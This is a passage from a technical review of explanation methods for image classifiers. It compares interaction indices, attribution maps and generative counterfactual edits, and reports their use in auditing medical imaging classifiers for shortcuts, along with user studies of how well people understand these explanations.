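Many image classifiers are built from ReLU units, which make the network a set of linear pieces whose second derivative is zero everywhere except at the joins. For example, $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ gives the same four scores as "both", but a program that samples its second derivative will find no interaction. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU, without retraining, with the smooth curve $\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta x})$, which follows the original more closely as $\beta$ increases. This means the explanation describes a slightly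 different network from the original classifier.

In a simulation with ten features and 20 interacting pairs, Integrated Hessians found the largest interactions faster than every other method tested except a sampled version of the Shapley index, which needed much more computation. In another test, Janizek and colleagues ran the methods on 1,000 inputs with 500 features each and estimated that the sampled Shapley index would take about 1,000 hours. They also applied Integrated Hessians to a network that predicts how leukaemia cells respond to pairs of drugs. The method found a strong negative interaction between venetoclax and artemisinin, which matched external data.

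Photographs are much harder because they contain so many values. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152, so a complete table of their interactions has about 2.4 billion entries, and a program has to estimate each entry from dozens or hundreds of points. Dividing the image into 64 squares leaves only 2,016 pairs of squares.

Squares don't solve the main problem, however, because the colour cast and the texture occupy the same pixels. An interaction between a square in the sky and a square in the grass is not an interaction between colour and texture. Computing the index for colour and texture requires versions of the photograph in which each changes separately, so the attribution method then depends on the same edits as a counterfactual method. Those edits don't always require a generator, since ordinary photo software can remove a colour cast and a slight blur removes fine texture,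 although the classifier may react to the blur itself.

A less demanding check is to compare two attribution paths, since the choice of path matters only when features interact, as Kavak and Wachinger show. On a path that adds the colour cast first and then the texture, the texture gets all the credit for "both", the colour cast gets it all for "either", and the two still share it equally for "average". But this path includes a version of the photograph with only the colour cast, which again has to come from an edit.

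### How edits merge features

Many fast counterfactual methods fit a linear approximation to the classifier and cross its boundary in a single direction. A linear approximation can't distinguish the three rules either. If the four combinations are equally common in the data, the best fits are

$$ab \approx -\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{a}{2} + \tfrac{b}{2}, \qquad a + b - ab \approx \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{a}{2} + \tfrac{b}{2},$$

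and "average" is already linear, with the same slopes of $\tfrac{1}{2}$. The shortest way across each boundary changes both features by the same amount, so under all three rules the edit fades the colour and the texture together.

Only the strength of the edit would differ. If the program stopped as soon as the real classifier changed its decision, both features would fade to 63% of their original strength under "both", 40% under "average" and 23% under "either". A viewer who sees only one of these edits can't compare its strength with the others.

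Bender and colleagues place the diffusion autoencoder and LeapFactual in this group because both produce one direction of change per classifier. Asking for a second edit doesn't help. In their CelebA tests, the diffusion autoencoder changed the same features in the same proportions on both attempts at each photograph.

Other methods separate edits by image region, as the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer does with its lock. This works for features such as a hat and a bow tie, which occupy different regions. But if the first edit removes a colour cast, it changes every pixel and leaves none for a second edit that would alter the texture.

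The table compares the methods. In the synthetic images, the two relevant features are the brightness of a small square and the brightness of the background, which occupy different regions. In CelebA they are hair colour and sex, which overlap because hairstyle is also a cue to sex. Diversity compares two edits of the same image and is 100 when they change unrelated features. Sparsity is 100 when an edit changes only one of the two relevant features.

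| Method | Diversity, squares | Diversity, CelebA | Sparsity, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion autoencoder | 0 | 0 | 20.8 |
| Smooth Counterfactual Explorer | 73.3 | 22.8 | 29.5 |
| DiDAE | 66.1 | 71.8 | 61.1 |

The Smooth Counterfactual Explorer's diversity drops sharply when the features overlap, as expected from its lock. The evidence is limited, because its CelebA result comes from a single run and the diversity scores on squares varied widely between runs. The oracle network also gives DiDAE an advantage on CelebA, as it did for unbiasedness. On tissue images, where staining covers the whole image, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer scored 0 for diversity and DiDAE only 7.9, so DiDAE has not solved the problem in general.

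### Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders

DiDAE stands for Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders, which Bender and colleagues described in full in October 2026. The method separates features by their direction in a latent space instead of their position in the image. It starts with a large pretrained encoder, which for ordinary photographs is the image half of CLIP. The encoder is frozen, meaning that nobody adjusts its weights. It turns an image into a list of numbers $z$, and a dictionary of directions $v_k$ describes this list as

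$$z \approx \bar{z} + \sum_k c_k v_k,$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the average over the training images and the coefficient $c_k$ records how strongly feature $k$ is present. Besides human labels and patterns in the data, the directions can come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large set of directions and describes each image with only a few of them. For photographs, Bender and colleagues used a public dictionary of 6,144 directions.

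A one-direction edit changes one coefficient from $c_k$ to $c'_k$:

$$z' = z + (c'_k - c_k)\, v_k.$$

The new value is that coefficient's maximum or minimum over a set of held-out images, which keeps the edit within the range of real data for that feature. A diffusion model then generates an image from $z'$. Like the diffusion autoencoder, it reuses the original photograph's noise to preserve what $z$ doesn't determine, such as the pose and layout. Colour and texture can have separate directions even though they occupy the same pixels.

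The program fits a linear approximation $P(z) = w \cdot z + b$ to the classifier's scores. Moving a distance $\delta$ along $v_k$ changes $P$ by $\delta \, (w \cdot v_k)$, so the program can calculate which way to move and whether the permitted range is large enough to cross the decision boundary.

With a large dictionary, changing the coefficient of one direction often isn't enough to move an image across the decision boundary. A pair edit then lowers one coefficient and raises another in the same step. Suppose an image has $P = 2$ and the boundary is at $P = 0$. Changing the first coefficient as far as permitted lowers $P$ by 1.5, and changing the second lowers it by 1. Neither change crosses the boundary alone, but together they lower $P$ to −0.5.

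Bender and colleagues used pair edits on a crocodile-versus-lizard classifier that had learned to rely on the animal's surroundings. The two highest-ranked pairs changed the animal, and the next three changed the surroundings, for example by replacing rocks with grass behind an unchanged lizard. The surroundings fill most of the picture, so a method restricted to a small region would have difficulty making such an edit.

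DiDAE can also search the whole dictionary for directions that matter to a classifier. It fits the approximation with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero, and keeps the remaining directions as candidates. It then edits many images along each candidate and ranks the candidates by their number of verified flips. A flip is verified if the real classifier changes its decision on the finished image, and if encoding that image again shows that the intended coefficient moved in the requested direction. For the fireboat classifier with the planted water-jet shortcut, the water-jet direction ranked first. It flipped the approximation on 444 images and the real classifier on 109 of them, and 92 of those 109 flips passed the second check.

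The linear approximation limits which interactions this search can find. Suppose a classifier uses only two features and responds when exactly one of them is present. Adding either feature raises the score if the other is absent and lowers it if the other is present. If all four combinations are equally common, these effects cancel, and the linear fit gives both features a coefficient of zero. The program would then discard both directions before making a single image.

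### The freight-car classifier

Bender and colleagues ran the search on a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars in ordinary ImageNet photographs, without planting a shortcut. The classifier used features from DINOv3, a different pretrained network from the one used for the dictionary. The most active direction in these photographs was automatically labeled "trains", which doesn't explain how the classifier tells the two classes apart.

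Only four directions had any verified flips. The top one was labelled "bin", but in the edited images it changed the body of the car, which is legitimate evidence for the class. "Tracks", a newly identified shortcut, came second with 40 verified flips. Graffiti, which earlier researchers had identified as a shortcut for freight cars, came third.

The edited images showed a central view down a track receding into the distance, although the label "tracks" had suggested that the classifier responds to rails anywhere in the picture. Often the edited image contained no car, and the classifier called the empty track a freight car. An attribution map of such a photograph might well highlight the rails, which would seem to confirm the wrong interpretation. Only comparing the original and edited images revealed the role of the viewpoint, which is a property of the whole composition.

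The edits don't isolate the viewpoint, though, because changing the scene into an empty track also removes the passenger car. The classifier has only two options, so it may choose "freight car" partly because nothing in the picture looks like a passenger car any more. A cleaner test would photograph or draw the same car from different viewpoints. The shortcut also seems to do little harm on real photographs, where the classifier mislabeled only 1 of 28 freight cars and 1 of 17 passenger cars with tracks. Bender and colleagues nevertheless used the edits to repair the classifier.

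### When a joint edit shows an interaction

A pair edit can flip a decision even if the two features don't interact. In the example with $P = 2$, the effects of 1.5 and 1 add up, and the decision flips because their sum is larger than 2. The same happens with "Average" at a threshold of 0.4. Testing for an interaction requires the scores of the original image, of each edit alone and of both edits together. DiDAE could produce all four images, but the ranking is based on the number of flips, and its pair edits swap one feature for another instead of removing both.

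Before DiDAE, *Explaining in Style* (2021) described how StylEx combines edits by repeatedly adding the most effective remaining change until the decision flips. With ten possible changes, this takes at most 55 trials, while testing every combination would take 1,024. Using up to ten changes, StylEx flipped 83.2% of decisions about perceived gender and 66.7% of decisions about species of wild cat. With an ordinary generator, the figures were 82.7% and 18.9%.

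The sick leaf needed three changes before the classifier called it healthy, and each change alone barely altered the probability. This could happen without any interaction between the changes, because effects that simply add up on the logit scale can seem to depend on each other when measured as probabilities. Suppose the logit for "healthy" is −4 and each change adds 1.5. One change raises the probability from 2% to 8%, and all three raise it to 62%. *Explaining in Style* notes that the individual changes did have a significant effect on the logit, which fits this simpler explanation.

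StylEx can also miss interactions. If either the colour cast or the texture is enough for the classifier, removing only one from a photograph that has both changes nothing, so a search that always picks the most effective single change would not favour either one. Photographs without the texture may help, since the colour cast does matter in them. But StylEx chooses its list of features by their average effect, which can be close to zero for a feature that raises the score in some photographs and lowers it in others.

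*Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) makes similar joint edits to faces, birds and plants with a text-to-image model. It prints the classifier's score on each image and marks each attribute as added or removed. If all the scores are logits, comparing them with the scores for single edits of the same image directly measures the interaction between attributes.

*Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (Baia and Cavallaro, 2025) tests every combination of up to three concepts without generating any images. Its method, DeX, explains a classifier that decides whether a photograph is private. A language model lists what is in the photograph. For each combination, the program subtracts a direction from the photograph's encoding, and the classifier labels the result. Ten listed concepts give 175 combinations. For a picture of a driving licence, one combination that flipped the decision was "license,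 woman, issuing agency".

DeX found at least one such combination for 99.4% of private photographs in one dataset and 92% in another. These flips don't show that the changes interact, because the part of the classifier that takes the encoding as input is linear and adds the changes up. Some flips may not reflect the named concepts either. When Baia and Cavallaro instead tried 200 random changes per photograph, at least one flipped the decision for 22% of photographs in the first dataset and 46% in the second. Requiring a confidence of 0.7 in the new decision cut these figures to 3% and 26%, while DeX's success rate stayed high.

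### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared attribution maps with generative counterfactuals on a classifier with planted, interacting global features. Bender and colleagues compared DiDAE's explanations only with those of other counterfactual methods. They planted some image-wide shortcuts, such as background brightness, but these competed with the correct feature and weren't designed to combine with it in a known way. Janizek and colleagues planted interactions with a known form, but in lists of numbers instead of images.

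Such an experiment would not be difficult to build, because a program can add a colour cast and a fine texture to any photograph. Researchers could train separate networks on labels that follow "both", "either" and "average", then confirm what each network learned by checking its scores on the four versions of each photograph. People who had seen only a network's explanations would then predict those scores. A fair test would include interaction indices and sets of several edits, since the example above shows that one map or one edited image isn't enough.

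## What the methods found in medical image classifiers

Medical images already contain image-wide features, so researchers don't need to plant them. The dyes in a tissue slide, the exposure of an X-ray and the colour balance of a skin photograph affect every pixel, and they vary with the hospital or camera as well as with the disease. A classifier can easily learn to use these features as shortcuts, and several teams have used counterfactual images to check for this.

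### Editing tiles from tumour slides

Some colorectal tumours have a fault in DNA repair called high microsatellite instability, or MSI-high, which affects the choice of treatment. Laboratories usually test for it directly, but a network can partly predict the result from an ordinary tissue slide. On these slides, the dye haematoxylin colours cell nuclei blue-purple and the dye eosin colours most other tissue pink. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) presents MoPaDi, a method built to show what such a network responds to.

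They cut each slide into tiles about a quarter of a millimetre across and kept those mostly inside the tumour. A diffusion autoencoder, which splits an image into a semantic code and a noise map, turned each tile into a semantic code of 512 numbers. The only label was each patient's MSI status, so the classifier combined the codes of all of that patient's tiles.

To explain a prediction, MoPaDi takes the five tiles on a slide that contribute most to it and edits each one separately. The edit shifts the tile's code $z$ along the gradient of the logit $s_c$ for the desired class:

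$$d = \nabla_z s_c(z), \qquad \hat{z} = z + 512\,\alpha\, d$$

The strength $\alpha$ ranges from 0.02 to 0.08. For a small shift, the logit rises by about $512\,\alpha\,\lVert d \rVert^2$. If the gradient has length 0.5 and stays constant throughout the shift, the weakest edit raises the logit by about 2.6 and the strongest by about 10.2. The generator decodes the shifted code with the tile's original noise map, which preserves much of the surrounding tissue. It draws no new noise, so the same tile and settings always give the same edit.

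A flipped decision in MoPaDi means that the classifier's prediction would change if that tile were its only input. The prediction for the patient, which uses all the tiles, might stay the same.

### The pathologists' survey

The MSI classifier was only moderately accurate. In cross-validation its AUC was 0.73, meaning it gave a random MSI-high patient a higher score than a random other patient 73% of the time. The AUC fell to 0.67 on 105 patients from another collection, which used frozen tissue rather than the paraffin-preserved tissue of the training slides. Žigutytė and colleagues therefore treat the edits as evidence about what this classifier learned, not about the biology of MSI.

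Three pathologists looked at 52 sequences of images, each running from an original tile to its edited version, and ticked features on a checklist for the first and last image. When the edit moved a tile towards MSI-high, glands broke down, cells grew in solid sheets and mucus increased. Edits in the other direction restored the glands and reduced the mucus. A cell-counting program also found more immune cells after edits towards MSI-high. Pathologists already associate all of these changes with MSI-high tumours.

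The checklist contained only features relevant to the task, so the survey was better at testing whether the classifier uses known features than whether it uses unexpected ones. A feature was also counted as present if any one of the three pathologists ticked it, so they may have agreed less about the changes than the results suggest.

In a separate blinded test, four raters sorted 300 tiles from several cancer types into real and synthetic. They mistook 41.7% of the synthetic tiles for real ones, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing, so they could tell the difference, but not reliably. They also tended to call doubtful tiles real.

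Žigutytė and colleagues then ran the edited tiles through three independent classifiers, each built on a different large pathology encoder. As the edits got stronger, the predictions of all three moved towards the intended class. The edits are therefore unlikely to depend on a quirk of one network, although all three classifiers had trained on the same slides as the original and could share its shortcuts.

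### Separating the stain from the tissue

Many edits also changed the tile's colour in ways that matched differences between hospitals, so the classifier might have been responding to the stain. To check, Žigutytė and colleagues made two hybrids of each original tile $x$ and its edited version $x_{\text{cf}}$. $x_{\text{stain}}$ has the original tissue structure with the edited tile's colours, and $x_{\text{struct}}$ has the edited structure with the original colours.

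With the scores of all four images, they could divide the change in the logit $f$ between stain and structure using the Shapley value. The interaction is

$$I = f(x_{\text{cf}}) - f(x_{\text{stain}}) - f(x_{\text{struct}}) + f(x),$$

which is the same four-term sum that distinguishes "both", "either" and "average". Each part gets its separate effect plus half the interaction:

$$\phi_{\text{stain}} = f(x_{\text{stain}}) - f(x) + \tfrac{I}{2}, \qquad \phi_{\text{struct}} = f(x_{\text{struct}}) - f(x) + \tfrac{I}{2}.$$

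Suppose the original tile has a logit of −4, the new stain alone raises it to −3, the new structure alone raises it to 2, and the two together raise it to 5. The separate effects are 1 and 6, and the interaction is $5 + 3 - 2 - 4 = 2$. Splitting the interaction equally gives stain 2 and structure 7, which add up to the full change of 9. But the split hides the interaction, because a classifier with separate effects of 2 and 7 and no interaction would give the same result.

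The table gives the medians across 108 patients, with the range covering the middle half of patients in brackets.

| Direction of the edit | Total change in the MSI-high logit | Structure | Stain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards MSI-high | +8.9 (7.2 to 10.1) | +7.4 (5.7 to 8.7) | +1.1 (0.4 to 2.4) |
| Away from MSI-high | −7.6 (−9.0 to −6.3) | −6.6 (−8.2 to −5.0) | −0.7 (−1.9 to −0.1) |

In the first row, structure and stain add up to 8.5 instead of 8.9 because medians need not add up, even when the numbers for every tile do. For example, three patients with structure effects of 5, 7 and 9 and stain effects of 4, 1 and 0 have totals of 9, 8 and 9. The median structure and stain effects are 7 and 1, which add up to 8, but the median total is 9.

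Structure dominated in every patient, which is good evidence that these edits work mainly by changing the tissue. The stain still matters somewhat, since adding 1.1 to the MSI-high logit triples the odds of MSI-high if the other class's logit stays the same. The split describes the edits more directly than it describes the classifier. If the generator changes the colours only slightly, the stain's contribution will be small even for a classifier that is very sensitive to colour.

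The split is approximate because no program can fully separate stain from structure. The stain-transfer program estimates the colours of the dyes and how much of each dye is at each point, then repaints one image with the other's colours. But a darker nucleus can mean either a heavier stain or a more abnormal cell. If the program separates the two incorrectly, part of the effect moves from one column to the other.

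Žigutytė and colleagues show Grad-CAM maps next to some of these tiles. The edited tiles and their hybrids can separate the effects of stain and structure on the classifier's prediction, but the maps can't, because both occupy the same pixels. This comparison is based on example images, and they leave a formal user study comparing counterfactual images with heatmaps to future work.

### From single tiles to whole slides

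A more basic restriction of MoPaDi is that it explains only a classifier built for the purpose, which takes codes from the generator's own encoder as input. This lets the generator draw much of what the classifier uses, but the classifier is weaker than the best MSI classifiers, and each new dataset needs its own autoencoder.

The generator also introduces errors of its own. When it turned healthy bowel lining into tumour, the edited tiles contained less connective tissue than real tumour tiles, and their share of epithelial cells, which line the bowel, was about 1.6 percentage points too high. A pathologist who saw only the edited tiles might attribute the extra cells to the classifier. In one breast cancer task, the error was in the opposite direction.

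Choosing tiles by their contribution doesn't always help either. In the breast cancer task, many of the selected tiles lacked the typical features of their class, and some contained only muscle with a few tumour cells. About 97% of edits from the more common type of breast cancer to the rarer one still flipped the classifier's decision.

*SCALE* extends the edits from single tiles to a whole slide. It picks a feature associated with the desired class from a dictionary of 12,288 directions learned from 141 million tiles. It then adds this feature to the tiles with the most attention and blends the edited tiles into their neighbours. Editing about 1% of the tiles was enough to change the classifier's prediction from one pattern of prostate cancer to a more aggressive one. Changing the prediction for a head-and-neck tumour from negative to positive for human papillomavirus required editing half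 the tiles, which suggests that the classifier relies on evidence spread across the slide.

Attention was a reasonable guide to where to edit. In all nine tasks, editing the most-attended tiles moved the prediction at least as far as editing the same number of random tiles. Six pathologists, who didn't know which method had made each image, judged *SCALE*'s images more plausible than those of other methods in 91.7% of comparisons. But in one example, the target probability reached 0.999 at 40% of full edit strength. Going to full strength nearly tripled the feature's activation but barely changed the prediction, so a strong edit can exaggerate how much an image must change to get the target prediction.

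*CPathOGen* (2026) reverses the order of MoPaDi's procedure. The user first specifies a change to the tissue and checks that the generated image contains it, then measures how the classifier responds. This makes it easier to say which change caused the response, but the user has to think of the change first.

### Removing and adding real tiles

In pathology, researchers can make counterfactuals without a generative model. Most slide classifiers treat the tiles as an unordered set of any size, so a researcher can remove real tiles or add tiles from another patient and still have a valid input. *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* (Kaczmarzyk, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses this property in a method called HIPPO. Removing tiles works like occlusion, except that no grey square replaces the missing tissue.

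In one test, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues planted a shortcut by adding a blue square, like a mark from a pathologist's pen, to every lymph-node slide without cancer. They then trained a classifier that made no errors on the test slides. Its attention heatmap was bright on the tumours, but removing the tumours didn't change its predictions. The classifier classified slides as cancerous because they had no blue square. A heatmap of a cancerous slide could not mark the missing square, and HIPPO's search found no tile with much effect. The direct way to test such a rule is to add a blue square to a cancerous slide.

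Removing tumours also exposed a weakness in a classifier that had no planted shortcut and had sorted all 129 test slides correctly. After Kaczmarzyk and colleagues removed every tile that touched a tumour, it still classified 27% of the 49 slides that had contained tumours as cancerous. Removing another millimetre of tissue around each tumour lowered this to 12%. The classifier may have learned that tumours alter the tissue around them, or it may have learned a poor decision boundary. When they added one tumour tile to each of 80 healthy slides, it missed the tumour in 33 of them, while three classifiers with lower accuracy on the original slides missed none.

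Attention heatmaps often disagreed with the results of removing tiles. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues tested classifiers that predict a patient's risk of death by removing the 1% of tiles with the most attention from slides with high predicted risk. In 45% of the melanoma slides and 40% of the breast cancer slides, removing those tiles raised the predicted risk, so a viewer who took the bright areas as signs of danger would have been wrong. The melanoma classifier ranked patients only slightly better than chance, so its heatmaps may have been unusually poor.

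Another test used 38 brain tumour slides on which a classifier had missed a mutation in the IDH gene. Removing the 20% of tiles with the most attention corrected 16% of these errors. Removing the 20% that HIPPO selected corrected 76%, even though the two selections typically shared 70% of their tiles. HIPPO had an advantage because it selects tiles by how much their removal changes the prediction, which is also what the test measures. Still, the result shows that two heatmaps can look very similar but differ on the tiles that decide the prediction.

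Attention did help explain one error. A classifier had missed the cancer on a slide where its attention was concentrated on fat, and removing the fat corrected the error. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues then added the same fat to the 42 cancerous slides that this classifier had got right, and only one prediction changed. So the fat caused the original error, but it did not generally mislead the classifier. *Towards interpretable prediction of recurrence risk in breast cancer* also uses attention maps for a first look and HIPPO to test whether the tumour is necessary and sufficient for the prediction.

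These comparisons provide little evidence about Integrated Gradients on tiles. HIPPO can establish that a tile matters, but a pathologist still has to guess which of the tile's features is responsible. MoPaDi's edits could help with that.

An image made from real parts can also be unrealistic. For example, a slide with its tumour cut out still has the tissue that grew around the tumour. Guo, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *MiMICRI*, had a similar problem when they swapped heart chambers between patients' MRI scans. The two medical experts who tried their tool found it helpful for judging which parts of the heart mattered. But they doubted that the recombined hearts were plausible, because the size and shape of one chamber depend on the others.

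### Eyeliner and dark X-rays

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) applied StylEx, the generator that trains alongside the classifier, to eight tasks using eye photographs, retinal photographs and chest X-rays. They showed the image changes that most influenced each classifier, one at a time, to a panel that included doctors, engineers and social scientists.

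Some changes were reassuring because they matched known signs of disease. The classifier for abnormal chest X-rays responded to an enlarged heart, and the one for cataracts responded to the spokes that a cataract forms in the lens. Other changes clearly revealed shortcuts. In photographs of the outside of the eye, thicker eyeliner raised the predicted chance of low haemoglobin. It also raised the predicted chance that the patient was female, and low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age.

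A paler eyelid margin influenced another classifier, which used the same kind of photograph to predict poorly controlled blood sugar. The panel suggested that this might reflect disease in the eyelid glands, which is more common in people with diabetes. A heatmap could be bright along the eyelid margin for both classifiers without showing that one was detecting makeup and the other possibly a sign of disease.

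The chest X-ray classifier also responded to exposure and was more likely to classify darker images as abnormal. (Lang and colleagues call this over-exposure in their results and underexposure in their abstract.) The panel attributed this to very ill patients often being X-rayed in bed with portable machines, whose exposure varies more. A heatmap would not have shown the response to exposure, because exposure affects the whole image.

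The panel couldn't interpret every change, and its explanations are hypotheses. Lang and colleagues also discarded any change that raised the classifier's output in some images and lowered it in others, to exclude unrealistic edits. This would also have removed any feature whose effect reverses depending on another feature, so the panel would never have seen it.

### Skin texture and pink light

The most thorough audit examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes, two of them from smartphone apps. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues trained a separate generator for each classifier on each of two image collections. They reported the work in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, later published as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (2023).

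The generator made two versions of each photograph, one that the classifier classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. Two dermatologists compared these versions without knowing which was which and described the differences in their own words. If the generator blurs every image slightly, the blur would appear as a difference between a generated image and the original photograph, but not between two generated images. Free descriptions could also reveal features that a checklist would have left out.

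The most common difference was darker pigment in the lesion, which dermatologists also use. But the classifiers also responded to hair, the texture of the skin around the lesion, and how pink the whole image was. Hair usually made a close-up image look more benign, and more textured skin did the same for two of the classifiers. DeGrave and colleagues suspect that saliency maps would have missed most of the features they found, because many overlap or spread across the image. Pigment colour and pattern, for example, both lie inside the lesion.

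DeGrave and colleagues also checked the effect of pinkness without a generator. They used an ordinary program to shift the colour of 20,260 photographs and recorded how each classifier's output changed. The results matched the dermatologists' findings, with pinker images moving one classifier's output towards benign and another's towards malignant. This is some of the best evidence that a counterfactual image can correctly reveal an image-wide feature, because the test used real photographs and changed only their colour. They could not test most of the other features this way, because no simple program can add or remove something like an irregular pigment pattern.

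Many of the malignant versions also had darker skin around the lesion. This could mean that the classifiers associate dark skin with malignancy, or that they respond to dim lighting. The generator may not have separated skin tone from lighting, so the images can't show which explanation is right. Both possibilities are worrying because cameras often reproduce dark skin poorly.

### Realistic lesions in the retina

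Realism and faithfulness diverged most clearly in a study of diabetic eye disease. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) used DVCE, which guides a diffusion model with the classifier and an adversarially robust helper model. They wanted images that would help teach doctors and patients as well as explain the classifier.

The generated retinal photographs were hard to tell from real ones. Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers tried to pick the generated photograph out of sets of three and succeeded 36.3% of the time, when guessing would give 33%. They did better than chance with cross-sectional scans of the retina. Five ophthalmologists then graded photographs for disease and were right about 81% of the real ones and 78% of the generated ones. Ilanchezian and colleagues had chosen generated images for this test that most participants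 in the first test had taken for real, so the result describes the method's more realistic images.

When Ilanchezian and colleagues switched off the robust helper and used only the ordinary classifier, the lesions added to healthy eyes were hardly visible. The obvious lesions in the final pictures therefore depend a lot on the helper, which was the less accurate of the two networks. But the diffusion model removed lesions even when only the ordinary classifier guided it. The researchers note that the diffusion model seems to smooth the image as it removes lesions, so some of the disappearance may come from the diffusion model and not from anything the classifier detected.

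The amount of disease in the edited image also depended on a setting that controls how close the edit stays to the original photograph. Loosening it produced more, larger and sharper lesions, although almost all the edited images had already flipped the classifier's decision at the tighter settings. A doctor who saw only the loosest version might conclude that the classifier reports disease only when the damage is severe.

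## Whether the explanations help people understand a classifier and repair it

An explanation can describe a classifier correctly and still mislead the reader, so researchers also judge attribution maps and counterfactual images by what people can do with them. In some studies, people try to predict a classifier's decisions or name the features it uses. In others, researchers use the explanations to remove a shortcut and measure whether the classifier improves.

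### Attribution maps compared with no explanation

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict the output of a network that labels objects in photographs. For each of 14 new photographs, participants said whether the network would find a cat or, in half the cases, a horse. They could study 12 similar photographs, which included correct detections, missed animals and false alarms. Half of the participants also saw an attribution map for each example. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the neurons of each layer.

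People with maps predicted 60.7% of the outputs correctly, and people without maps predicted 55.1%. If the maps had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large in about 4.5% of such studies. Both groups overrated the network. They expected it to be right 67.3% of the time, but it was right on only 6 of the 14 photographs, and they predicted fewer than half of its errors. Someone who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71%, because the network reported the animal in six photographs that contained it and four that didn't. (Participants had no way of knowing these proportions.)

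The maps also changed what people paid attention to. When participants listed the features they thought the network used, 83.9% of those named by the group with maps were ones a map could highlight, such as legs and ears, compared with 54.6% in the group without maps. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that maps may draw attention away from properties with no particular location, such as contrast and lighting.

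Bender and colleagues cite user studies by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) in which attribution maps did not help people judge a model's decisions any more than the nearest training examples did. Automatic scores for the maps barely predicted how useful people found them in the task, so a good deletion score is weak evidence that a map will help people.

A bad attribution map can be worse than no map. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which one group saw maps that marked visually striking parts of the image but had nothing to do with the classifier. These participants became worse at predicting the classifier's decisions.

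### Counterfactual X-rays compared with heatmaps

The best result for counterfactual images comes from *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022). Their classifier distinguished X-rays of normal lungs from those with cloudiness that suggests pneumonia, and was right on 91.7% of test images. They edited the X-rays with a CycleGAN, a pair of GANs that translate images from one class to the other and back, and added a penalty for any edited image that the classifier did not put in the other class. With this penalty, 94.7% of edits flipped the classifier's decision, compared with 37.8% for an ordinary CycleGAN.

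The analysis included 118 people, only eight of whom had experience in health care. One group saw counterfactual X-rays, a second saw LRP maps, and a third saw LIME maps. Each person predicted the classifier's decisions on 12 X-rays, using an explanation of each one. The classifier had got half of them wrong. A slider faded the original X-ray into the edited image or the heatmap. Afterwards, participants described what they thought the classifier looked for.

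The table gives the advantage of the counterfactual group, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Over LRP | Over LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the classifier's decisions | 1.47 | 1.55 |
| Describing what it looks for | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Trust in the classifier | 0.58 | Not significant |

The abstract reports that people trusted the classifier more with counterfactual images than with LIME or LRP maps, but the results support this only for LRP. The LIME group trusted the classifier about as much as the counterfactual group did, although it understood the classifier much less well.

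The first row probably overstates how much people learned, because a counterfactual reveals the answer. If the edit clears a cloudy lung, the classifier must have predicted "pneumonia". The heatmaps didn't reveal the answer, since they tended to highlight the same areas for both decisions.

The descriptions are better evidence. Participants earned points for mentioning cloudiness or its absence, and people who had seen heatmaps often named organs or regions instead, such as the abdomen. But every group saw explanations, so the study can't show how much the counterfactuals helped compared with no explanation. Mertes and colleagues caution that their method suits textures such as cloudiness, and that the advantage may not carry over to tasks that depend on the presence or position of objects.

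### Counterfactual images compared with plain examples

In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) gave counterfactuals a harder test. They used a program to draw pictures of two invented animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. Stretchies also tended to be redder and to have rounder blocks, so a classifier could use colour and shape as shortcuts. With the program, the researchers could change one feature at a time and measure how much the classifier relied on it.

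Researchers recruited 240 people and analysed the answers of 192. One group saw rows of counterfactuals in which an animal of one kind gradually turned into the other. A second group saw 50 ordinary pictures, sorted into five columns by the classifier's score. A third saw "concepts", patterns that a program had found in the network's internal activity, illustrated by pictures with the matching regions highlighted. Everyone then said whether each of five features was relevant to the classifier, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

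| Feature | Relevant | Counterfactuals | Sorted examples | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 100% | 85.9% | 45.8% |
| Colour of the animal | Yes | 82.3% | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| Shape of the blocks | Yes | 90.3% | 93.0% | 32.2% |
| Colour of the background | No | 79.0% | 95.8% | 18.6% |
| Posture | No | 71.0% | 70.4% | 32.2% |
| All five | | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |

Counterfactuals did not differ significantly from sorted examples overall, but they did significantly better on leg position and colour and significantly worse on the background. The concept group did worse than guessing. Sixt and colleagues had expected highlighted regions to work badly here because colour and shape occupy the same pixels, but they did not test attribution maps.

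The errors about the background arose because the counterfactuals changed it slightly. The classifier was an invertible network, which can turn its own internal features back into an image, so the change did not come from a separate generator. On the program's scale, the background changed by 0.045 on average, compared with 0.440 for the animal's colour. Even so, 21 of the 62 people in this group noticed the change, and 12 of them concluded that the background mattered.

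These 12 people were partly right. Changing only the background flipped 2.6% of the classifier's decisions, while changing only the shape of the blocks flipped 3.9%. The researchers expected the classifier to ignore the background because it was unrelated to the class in the training data, and its effect on the score had no consistent direction.

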